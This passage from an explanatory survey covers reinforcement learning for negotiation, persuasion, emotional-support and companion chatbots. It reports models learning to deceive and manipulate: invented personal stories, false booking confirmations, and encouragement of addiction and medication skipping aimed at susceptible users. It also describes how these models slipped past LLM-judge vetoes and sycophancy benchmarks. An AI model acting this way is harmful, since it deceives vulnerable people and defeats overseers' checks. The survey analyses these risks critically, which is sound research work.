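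He and colleagues also built agents that wrote word by word, and found that the separation improved bargaining even before reinforcement learning. On the Craigslist task, the word-by-word imitation agent averaged a utility of −0.32 with people and reached a deal in 75% of its talks, compared with 0.06 and 84% for the three-part one. The separation didn't fix the stubbornness that the utility reward produced. Trained on that reward, the word-by-word agent reached a deal in 31% of its talks and the three-part agent in only 22%. But the separation did keep the agents from collapsing into a few stock phrases, as the word-by-word agents did on the Craigslist task after training on the three rewards. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the utility-trained agent's output and all of the other two agents' output. The simulated partner was fixed here too, so fixing the partner was not enough to keep the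 language varied. In the books-and-hats comparison, He and colleagues left out the regular updates on human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues had used.

The separation offers less protection against lying. The generator reuses sentences written by people who were told to embellish. One buyer pleaded for a lower price, saying their mother was "very sick". The generator selects sentences that fit the conversation and cannot check whether they are true.

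### Describing a bargaining style in words

Fairness and length are easy to express as formulas, but other aims are not. A user may recognize flexibility in a salary negotiation, for example, without being able to define it. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, let a user explain the aim to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which then supplied the reward.

The user provides three sample negotiations, says whether each one has the desired style, and adds a short reason. After every training dialogue, GPT-3 receives these examples and the new negotiation, and answers whether the agent bargained in that style. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The agents play the books-and-hats game by exchanging dialogue acts instead of sentences, and their partner is again a fixed imitation model.

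To check GPT-3's answers, Kwon and colleagues gave each style an exact definition that GPT-3 never saw.

| Style | Hidden definition | Agent's points minus partner's | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than the partner | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than the partner | 2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 82% |

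GPT-3's answers matched the definitions about 90% of the time. Agents trained on those answers negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained directly on the definitions. In a pilot study, ten people chose their own styles and rated how well the resulting negotiations matched them. The average rating was 3.72 out of 5, compared with 1.56 for agents trained towards the opposite style.

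Unlike the push-over and competitive definitions, which concern the result, the versatile and stubborn definitions concern how the agent behaves. A judge of this kind can therefore discourage a specific bad habit, such as the repeated demands that Lewis and colleagues had found, without anyone writing a formula for it. But the user has to know about the habit to describe it. There is also reason for caution about the high deal rates, because they come from bargaining with the same kind of accommodating partner that had misled the earlier agents. The ten participants read negotiations but never bargained with an agent.

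### Changing the reward or the partner

Chawla and colleagues returned to sentences and to human opponents, and asked whether it was better to correct the reward or the practice partner. For the reward they borrowed a formula from economics:

reward = own points − a × (partner's lead, if any) − b × (own lead, if any)

The agent is selfish when a and b are both 0, and "fair" when both are 0.75. A deal that gives the agent 8 points and its partner 0 is worth 8 to a selfish agent but only 2 to a fair one, while a 6–6 split is worth 6 to either.

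The researchers trained selfish and fair agents against three partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent and a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had themselves trained against the imitation model. Both sides scored zero if a dialogue reached 20 messages, which penalized pairs of agents that refused to compromise. Roughly 100 people then bargained with each of the six resulting agents.

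| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.79% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.44% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.71% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.15% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.00% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.15% |

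The first row is the standard method of Lewis and colleagues. Training with a selfish partner instead of an accommodating one halved the share of failed talks and raised people's scores by about 1.5 points, although the agent's reward still ignored those scores. Greedy demands now sometimes led to failed negotiations, so the zero score for failure affected training. The new agent also found deals that suited both sides. In one negotiation, the person valued only the single book and got the full 10 points, while the agent got 7.

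Practising against a fair partner had the opposite effect. A selfish agent trained that way lost nearly a quarter of its negotiations with people, presumably because its training partner had been easy to exploit.

Chawla and colleagues rank the selfish agent with the selfish partner above all the others. Its combined score with people was the highest, at 12.09, but the best fair agent reached 11.91 and the standard errors are above 0.4. The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly. People were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better, and fewer walked away from them. There is good evidence that either change improves on the standard method, but little evidence about which change is better. The experiment measured points, walkaways and people's opinions of the agents, but not whether feigned interest had become rarer.

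Chawla and colleagues tried training the agent against a variety of partners, so that it would learn to be firm with some and flexible with others, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. Kwon, Hae and colleagues later argued in *ASTRA* (2025) that a fixed reward for the final score tends to produce a rigid bargaining style. They trained a selfish agent based on Chawla and colleagues' approach and ran 100 negotiations between it and a prompted language model. The selfish agent reached a deal every time but scored only about the same as its partner, with 18.86 points to 19.06.

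### CICERO

CICERO, the most ambitious system of these years, did not use reinforcement learning for the wording of its messages. Meta (formerly Facebook) built it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then all move at once. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that CICERO had played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

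CICERO consists of a planner and a dialogue model. The planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses a move. It relies on models trained by reinforcement learning in games against copies of themselves, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The dialogue model learned by imitation from human games containing 12.9 million messages and never received a reward for winning.

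CICERO's planner gives the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. If the plan is to take Bulgaria with Italy's help, the dialogue model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the intent or strategically unwise. In expert ratings of 126 situations, 93% of the dialogue model's messages were consistent with the plan even before filtering, compared with 76% for a version given neither the intent nor the state of the board.

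During play, the intent contains the move that CICERO actually plans to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to maximize honesty and make coordination easier, but acknowledge that CICERO may reveal an attack to its target. An agent trained end to end on victories would have an incentive to send a reassuring message before attacking. CICERO's dialogue model did not learn to write such messages from a reward, although the human games it imitated contain many lies.

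Reinforcement learning still influences the conversation through the planner. The planner proposes the move that is best for CICERO among those the other player might plausibly accept. It makes a new plan whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the latest one. CICERO can therefore promise support to an ally, change its plan two messages later and attack that ally, even though the promise matched its plan when it was sent.

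## Donations and eased distress as rewards, 2019–2024

A program can work out each player's score in a bargaining game from the final deal. Persuasion and emotional support are harder to score because they aim to change something in the other person, such as their willingness to give money or how anxious they feel. Two collections of conversations between people made these outcomes measurable, one by recording donations and the other by recording distress ratings. A group at Berkeley later used both to train language models.

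### Counting donations

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to talk in pairs about the charity Save the Children. One worker in each pair, chosen at random as the persuader, received tips and sample sentences and tried to get the other to donate part of their pay for the task. The other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to the whole payment.

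The PersuasionForGood collection contains 1,017 dialogues. Of the people being persuaded, 545 (54%) donated, as did 424 of the persuaders (42%). The average donation was only 35 cents, but it came out of the workers' own pay, so it is better evidence of persuasion than a stated willingness to give.

Asking for the amount in private showed that many people did not donate what they had agreed to. Wang and colleagues annotated 300 of the dialogues by hand and found 236 people who had agreed to donate during the conversation. Of these, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. A reward based on the transcript alone would have counted all 236 as successes, including any who said yes just to end the conversation.

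The recorded amounts are less reliable than the record of who gave. For 300 of the dialogues, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reports a median donation of 25 cents but a mean of $39.74. Workers could give no more than their pay, so a few impossibly large entries probably inflate the mean. Anyone training a model on the amounts has to correct or cap such entries, or the entries will dominate the average reward.

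### Rating distress

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, a similar resource for emotional support. Before each conversation, a help-seeker chose a problem, such as a job crisis or a breakup, named their main emotion, and rated its intensity from 1 to 5 (most intense). They rated it again afterwards. The outcome is the first rating minus the second, so a drop from 5 to 2 is an improvement of 3 points.

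The supporters were crowd workers too, but they first had to pass a tutorial on exploring a problem, comforting the person and suggesting action. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The final collection has 1,053 dialogues, which lasted 23 minutes on average.

The average rating fell from 4.04 to 2.14, which Liu and colleagues take as proof that the support worked. There are several reasons for caution:

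- An improvement of at least one point was one of the criteria for keeping a dialogue. If the averages cover only the dialogues that were kept, as they appear to, this selection made the fall larger.
- Some help-seekers misread the scale and gave a high number when they felt good. The researchers reviewed 130 dialogues with little or no recorded improvement, and revised the ratings in 92% of them using other evidence, such as the help-seeker's comments.
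- About a quarter of the conversations concerned past problems rather than current ones, and it is unclear what it means for the distress of a past problem to ease within 23 minutes.
- There was no comparison group, so the ratings can't show how much people would have improved after a chat about something else.

The rating can still serve as a reward, since training needs only a score that is higher for better conversations. But a model trained on it learns to do whatever leads people to report a lower number right after a chat. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the supporters and didn't train on the ratings. People who tried one of these models preferred it to the original model in 73 of 100 comparisons.

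### Learning from recorded conversations

*The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes an earlier charity system trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. Most of these concern how the agent talks rather than what the other person gives. PersuasionForGood and ESConv let researchers use the recorded result of a conversation instead.

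Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such records without new conversations. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) argues that this suits dialogue because it requires neither practice on people nor a realistic simulator. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) had already trained dialogue agents this way, using only conversations between people.

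Offline reinforcement learning can learn from both the failed and the successful conversations in the records, while the simplest method would imitate only the successful ones. Suppose one persuader convincingly answers a worry about wasted money but never asks for an amount, and gets nothing. Another, talking to someone without that worry, asks for a dollar and gets it. No one in the records did both. The algorithm works backwards from the end of each conversation, as NJFun's did, and values each message by what tends to follow from the situation it creates. The convincing answer gets a high value even though its own conversation failed, because it leads to a situation in which other people donated when asked. The trained policy can then answer the worry and ask for the dollar.

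With a language model, these values adjust the probability of each token:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(α × (Q − V))

The old probability comes from a model that imitates the records. Q is the expected final reward after choosing this token, V is roughly the expected reward after choosing the best one, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. If α is 1 and a token's expected donation is 70 cents below the best option's, the token keeps about half its weight, because e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.5.

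The algorithm can't try out messages, so it has to estimate the value of ones that nobody in the records sent. When it looks for the best option, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. A policy trained by talking to people would send the message and lower the estimate when it failed. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training usually fails because of this overestimation. Its remedy is to use pessimistic value estimates for uncertain options and penalize the policy for moving far from the original model.

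That remedy keeps the policy close to what people did in the records, so the records have to contain some good moves. NJFun's did because the system chose actions at random during training, but people don't explore this way in conversation. The PersuasionForGood persuaders were crowd workers with a page of tips, and 46% of the people they talked to gave nothing. If none of the persuaders knew how to win over a sceptic, the records don't contain the moves the algorithm would need to combine to do it.

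### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tried to supply the missing moves. They reasoned that it is easier to see what someone should have said after reading the rest of the conversation. If a donor turns out to be worried about waste, for example, a model that knows this can suggest an earlier reply that deals with it. The method has four steps:

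1. **Find a poor reply.** GPT-3.5 receives a finished conversation, picks three messages that could have been better and writes a replacement for each. The program keeps one of the three at random.
2. **Continue from there.** A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 of the original dialogues writes the rest of the conversation for both sides. Without fine-tuning, language models wrote people who were too agreeable. Hong and colleagues also trained a version on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards, and used it now and then to produce harder cases.
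3. **Score the result.** GPT-3.5 estimates the donation or the final level of distress.
4. **Train.** The researchers add the new conversations to the original ones until there are five times as many, and train a small language model (LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters) on all of them by offline reinforcement learning.

In one counselling example, a student feels crushed by parental pressure over school, and the supporter warns against waiting too long to see a counsellor. GPT-3.5 sensibly points out that this adds to the pressure and suggests asking when the student might feel ready. In the continuation, the student asks about free counsellors, and the supporter falsely claims to be one. The student ends by thanking the supporter, and GPT-3.5 estimates that the student's distress has fallen from 4 to 2. The conversation, including that claim, goes into the training data with a reward of 2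 points.

The same thing can happen in step 1. One suggested improvement to a donation appeal is an apparently invented story about Ahmad, a Syrian boy who can now go to school. The trained agent also made false claims, such as telling a person who had mentioned their own children, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer." A human persuader might say this truthfully, and ESConv's supporters learned to share their own experiences to show empathy. A language model that learns to do the same has no experiences to share, and the reward did not penalize inventing them.

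### Predicted and observed rewards

About four-fifths of the training conversations are synthetic, so their rewards are predictions about fictional people. Predicting donations is fairly simple. GPT-3.5 uses six labelled examples to check that the conversation has reached a decision, then five more to find the amount. But this is only the amount promised, and many people in the original experiment didn't keep their promises.

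Distress is harder to score because the text may not reveal it. GPT-3.5 predicted the final distress rating for each generated conversation from its text and starting rating, with ten complete ESConv dialogues and their before-and-after ratings as examples. It had to rely on what the help-seeker wrote, and people often say thank you whether or not they feel better. The examples were drawn at random from a collection that mostly excluded conversations without improvement, which would tend to make the predictions too optimistic. Hong and colleagues don't report how well the predictions matched real ratings. If the errors were systematic, training would favour conversations that GPT-3.5 rates as comforting over ones that comfort people. Later systems took the whole reward from a simulated person's mood.

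This makes the tests with real people important. Fifteen people tried the donation agents and had nine conversations each. They could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. Fifteen people also tried the counselling agents and rated their distress before and after, as in ESConv. GPT-3.5 played the simulated donors, who were philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical. The table gives average results.

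| Agent | Donation, real people | Donation, simulated people | Fall in distress, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 prompted to reason step by step | not tested | not tested | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 with a search over strategies | $0.42 | $0.35 | not tested |
| Imitation of the best original dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
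| Offline learning from dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
| Offline learning with hindsight rewriting | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

The full method had the best result in every column. Hong and colleagues say that it greatly outperforms existing agents, but their evidence comes mainly from the simulation, the only test for which they claim a statistically significant difference. With real people, it raised 5 cents more on average than the next best agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Its donations had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so the standard error would be about 11 cents even if all fifteen people talked to it three times.

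Hong and colleagues' agent led the next best agent by 21 cents with simulated donors. They attribute this to the larger share of unfriendly and sceptical donors in the simulation, since their agent does best with sceptics. But GPT-3.5 may also have been persuaded by the kind of message it had recommended in step 1. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The counselling result is somewhat more encouraging. The agent's average improvement was 1.7 points, 0.3 more than the next best, and people rated its suggestions as more helpful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.4). But each person picked a problem from ESConv's list and talked about it in every conversation. Some may have been acting, and if so, their distress ratings are weak evidence of relief.

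### Does guilt raise donations?

The two imitation agents raised the least money from real people. Hong and colleagues observed that agents trained without reinforcement learning either failed to adapt or became "overly aggressive" after a first refusal. When one person declined, the agent trained on the original dialogues asked for a dollar and added, "Surely that isn't too much to ask?" Hong and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the training data, which contained only successful conversations. A model trained only on cases where persistence after a refusal worked doesn't learn that it often fails. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so rewarding donations need not teach an agent to pressure people if pressure puts them off.

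It is hard to establish from the records whether guilt appeals put people off. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used three language models to label the persuaders' 10,600 messages in PersuasionForGood with 41 strategies. Their main model labelled messages in 104 dialogues as attempts to make the other person feel guilty, such as asking "Don't you want to help stop that?" after mentioning starving children. Of those dialogues, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the rest. The later the guilt appeal first appeared, the lower the donation rate was.

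| First guilt appeal | Dialogues | Ended in a donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 56.0% |
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Midway | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |

Guilt may appear to backfire only because persuaders chose when to use it, and they may have turned to it because they were already failing. Suppose guilt has no effect, that 60% of willing people and 10% of reluctant people donate, and that persuaders try guilt only on the reluctant. Dialogues with guilt would then have a donation rate of 10%, and guilt would appear to reduce donations. The timing fits this explanation well. Someone who hears a guilt appeal near the end has usually had several chances to say yes, so the late group should contain many people who had already decided not to give.

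Prior willingness can make a difference that large, at least in simulation. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompted agents on simulated donors. The agents succeeded with 96% to 100% of donors who were very keen to give at the start, but with only 8% to 50% of those who were set against it. A language model judged success from the donor's apparent intention, and no money changed hands.

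Petrova and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try to correct for it by controlling for how positive and how interested the other person sounded. The odds of a donation with a guilt appeal were still only 0.60 times the odds without one. However, they averaged positivity and interest over the whole conversation, including replies to the guilt appeal itself, so the averages mix the person's attitude beforehand with any effect the appeal had.

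The early appeals are the most informative, because the persuader had less time to meet resistance. Seventeen of those 37 dialogues ended in a donation, and about 21 would have at the rate for dialogues without guilt. That difference isn't statistically significant, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the late group differs reliably from the dialogues without guilt. The labels are also uncertain. The other two models labeled only 35 and 36 dialogues as containing guilt, and all three agreed on 16, although for each model the donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower in the dialogues it labeled that way.

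The same problem affects strategies that seem to work. Dialogues in which the persuader offered something in return, typically to match the other person's gift, ended in a donation 72.2% of the time, but persuaders tend to offer a match after the other person has agreed to donate. Wang and colleagues had found that explaining how to donate was the only one of their ten strategies linked to more donations, and noted that people who already meant to give were more likely to ask how.

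This difficulty also affects an offline learner, though to a lesser degree. The learner evaluates each message given the conversation so far, so it can compare guilt appeals with other replies that also follow two refusals. But it can't account for reluctance that the person hasn't expressed, and with about a hundred guilt dialogues it has few close comparisons. A fairer test would randomize whether and when persuaders use guilt. Wang and colleagues randomized who persuaded whom, but let the persuaders choose what to say.

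## User approval as the reward and the targeting of susceptible users, 2023–2025

The donation and distress rewards each came from about a thousand conversations, and researchers had to pay people for every one. A company with a popular chatbot gets free feedback when its users press a thumbs-up button, ask for a different reply or stop writing. These signals measure whether the user approved at the time. A thumbs-up can come from someone who wants help to stop gambling or from someone who wants to hear that one more lottery ticket is fine.

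### Companion chatbots rewarded for engagement

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company tried to make people talk to these bots for longer and come back more often. Hiring people to judge which replies were engaging would have been slow and expensive, so they used three proxies that the app already recorded:

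- **Continuation.** A reply counts as good if the user goes on to send another message (in later tests, two more).
- **Retries.** A reply counts as good unless the user presses the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars.** The app asks users to rate 5% of replies, from one star to four.

Irvine and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these labels from the conversation so far. For each user message, the main chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself didn't learn anything, and the researchers describe the method as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

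They tested it on live users, comparing randomly chosen groups with and without this selection. The longest test followed new users for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the same chatbot without selection.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
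| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would make that about 13. The abstract also claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but no table in the paper shows an increase above 51%.

Selecting for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so two measures of engagement can rank methods differently. A reply that ends on a cliffhanger, for example, may get one more message today without bringing anyone back next month. Predicting four-star ratings made conversations only 1.2% longer, within the margin of error, perhaps because 84% of ratings were already four stars. None of the tests measured whether the conversations were good for users.

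### Training on a thumb

Users of a chat app normally see one reply to a message and either like it or don't. To train the chatbot itself on such feedback, a company needs a method that can learn from single replies, each rated on its own. The popular methods of the time needed pairs of replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for instance, learns from two replies to the same message and a label showing which one a rater preferred.

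Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge a result as a gain or loss from some reference point. With its default weights, KTO assigns each reply a value:

value of a liked reply = σ(β × (r − z))

value of a disliked reply = σ(β × (z − r))

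Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z measures how far the model's replies in general have moved from the original model's. β is a constant, often 0.1, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value.

If training makes a liked reply ten times as likely, but the model's replies in general have shifted by the same factor, then r − z is zero and the value is 0.5, as it was before training. To raise the value, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked replies from the rest.

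In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it learned only from verdicts on individual replies. It is also somewhat resistant to careless ratings. Its S-curve is flat at both ends, so a reply that is very hard to learn has little effect on the model. If people disagree about the same reply to the same message, KTO moves the model towards the majority's view.

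### Four situations with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what happens when a company trains on thumbs again and again. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, starting from some of about 130,000 situations written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
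2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The average is the conversation's score.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. The rest are not used.
4. KTO updates the model on these examples, and the new model starts again at step 1.

The training used only an outcome reward, the simulated user's approval. The conversations were short, with one or two replies to rate in each. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten replies, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase further.

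| Situation | What the simulated user approves of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted by drink, drugs, gambling, theft or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance: the user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails | Anything except news of the failure | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
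| Action advice: the user is unsure whether to do something risky | The conversation in general, after taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users take the risk |
| Political questions: the user hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The booking lies show most clearly how users with ordinary wishes can reward deception. The user can't see the failed attempt, so an invented confirmation looks like a real one and gets the same high rating. A model that admits the error gets a low rating for something that wasn't its fault. The simulated users gave their rating before turning up at the hotel, so even sensible users with harmless requests could reward the lie.

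In the therapy talk setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the action advice setting, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug, and the model suggested taking a little break. When the patient later reported feeling wonderful, the model congratulated them.

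Williams and colleagues had expected the model's safety training to do more to prevent harmful behaviour. The original model almost always behaved well, except in some cases in action advice, and KTO could only reinforce behaviour that the model tried. But the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in three versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when training used a simpler method, imitating only the best-rated conversations.

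### Singling out the susceptible 2%

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction will reward it for encouraging them, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users approved when the chatbot validated what they wanted to do, while the others approved of replies that were kind but set limits. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as people who make their own decisions.

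Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while continuing to treat the other 98% appropriately. Williams and colleagues show two replies from one such model to the same message from a chef who has shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff were incompetent and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

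When people disagree about the same reply to the same prompt, KTO favors the majority's preference. The notes about the user are part of the prompt, however, so susceptible users are the majority among prompts that describe a gullible user, even though the other group makes up 98% of users overall. The model can therefore give each group the replies it approves of, which scores higher than any compromise between them.

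In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. They argue that the absolute number of examples matters instead. A language model can talk about Paris even though only a tiny fraction of its training text concerns Paris, and a service with ten million users could likewise have plenty of examples from a group that makes up 2% of them.

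The notes more or less told the model whom to target, so Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious cues, with half the users susceptible:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes showed only that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.
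- **First message only.** Without notes, and with messages that gave little away, the model had trouble telling the groups apart from a single message but managed it over two turns.
- **No difference at the start.** When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to find out during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

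The last result means that targeting can also harm people who would never have rewarded the behaviour. If the model can't identify the kind of user with certainty, the best-scoring reply depends on how common each kind is.

### Why safety data and an LLM judge fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler was to mix safety training into every round, using public datasets in which people had marked the more harmless of two replies. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training examples. Those examples teach a model how to answer the questions they contain but little about what to tell a gullible gambler, and the simulated gamblers' ratings still rewarded harmful replies.

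The other remedy was an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, that vetoed conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, removing them from training whatever the user thought of them. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned some vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version eliminated it or was clearly best.

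They failed for different reasons in different situations. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. The blog post reports that the judge was eventually vetoing almost 100% of the therapy conversations. The researchers think the model extrapolated. Suppose a reply expressing gentle sympathy with the urge to drink gets a slightly higher rating than one discouraging it, and both are mild enough to pass the judge. The model learns that more sympathy means more approval, and moves on to replies far worse than any it had trained on. Removing every harmful example from the training data may therefore not be enough if slightly worse replies consistently get better ratings among the harmless examples that remain.

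In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often missed the harm. It vetoed false claims of success, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The model answers that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. A user who gives up on the festival never learns that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive, but this didn't help much.

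The change of tactic arguably left users worse off, because someone given a false confirmation will eventually find out, while someone who has decided that festivals are tiring has no reason to suspect a deception. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each form of manipulation is removed.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tried three public tests of the kind a company might normally use to catch a model like this before release. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One checks whether a model's answer to a quiz question changes when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. The third gives the model the beginnings of sentences and measures how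 offensive its completions are.

Training only on susceptible therapy users slightly raised the scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. The tests contain no gullible users, so they measure how the model treats everyone else. In the action-advice setting, sycophancy scores improved as the harmful behaviour increased.

Adding safety data made this worse. The therapy model then scored considerably better on the tests but remained about as harmful to susceptible users, so a company relying on the scores would have concluded that the data had made the model safer.

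The harmful habits extended beyond the exact situations in which the model had learned them. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings, which it had never been trained to handle. The tests missed these habits because they didn't include questions that would reveal them. When a reader suggested running the tests with the susceptible users' notes attached, a researcher replied that this would probably reveal much more sycophancy. That would be easy to do, but only for someone who already suspects which notes matter, since a tester who doesn't know that the model treats people who like red differently has no reason to mention red.

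Asking the model for its reasons was not a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues told one of their therapy models to write down its reasons privately before replying. It occasionally wrote that it was exploiting the user, but far more often that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. When one prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die after taking methamphetamine, the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. These notes are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's output, and the researchers used a rather extreme prompt that asked for ever deeper motives.

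### How much depends on the simulated users

One objection is that Williams and colleagues built simulated users who reward bad behaviour and then found that the model behaved badly. They concede part of this. Their simulated booking tool failed every time, which a real one wouldn't, and the simulated users who asked for action advice always enjoyed the risk they took. They say they wanted to show that manipulation *can* emerge in plausible conditions, and that the experiments don't measure how common it would be.

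Their main reply is that only a small minority of real users would have to resemble the simulated ones. People sometimes approve of flattery, give their rating before the consequences arrive, or fail to notice what a chatbot has done on their behalf. If 2% of users consistently behave in these ways, and the model can recognize them, it can earn more reward by treating them differently.

This is a good answer to the claim that most people aren't susceptible, but it doesn't establish that real feedback from the minority is consistent enough to learn from. A simulated susceptible user approves of validation every time, while a real person with a drinking problem may welcome it one day and resent it the next. Susceptible users may also be harder to recognize in practice than in the main experiment, where the notes described them as gullible. In the experiments with subtler cues, 50% of users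 were susceptible, so Williams and colleagues never tested subtle cues with a small minority of susceptible users.

The objection applies less to the booking result, which could occur with any user who rates the chatbot before finding out whether the booking exists. Customer satisfaction scores collected at the end of a support chat have the same weakness.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, partly because it could be unethical to try such training on people with addictions. They cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves or others happened on platforms known to optimize for user feedback. One was the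 suicide of a man who had been talking to a bot on Chai's app. The published messages resemble those of the trained models, and Williams and colleagues suggest that engagement training could have contributed. There is no direct evidence that it did, and a chatbot can encourage someone's despair without such training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

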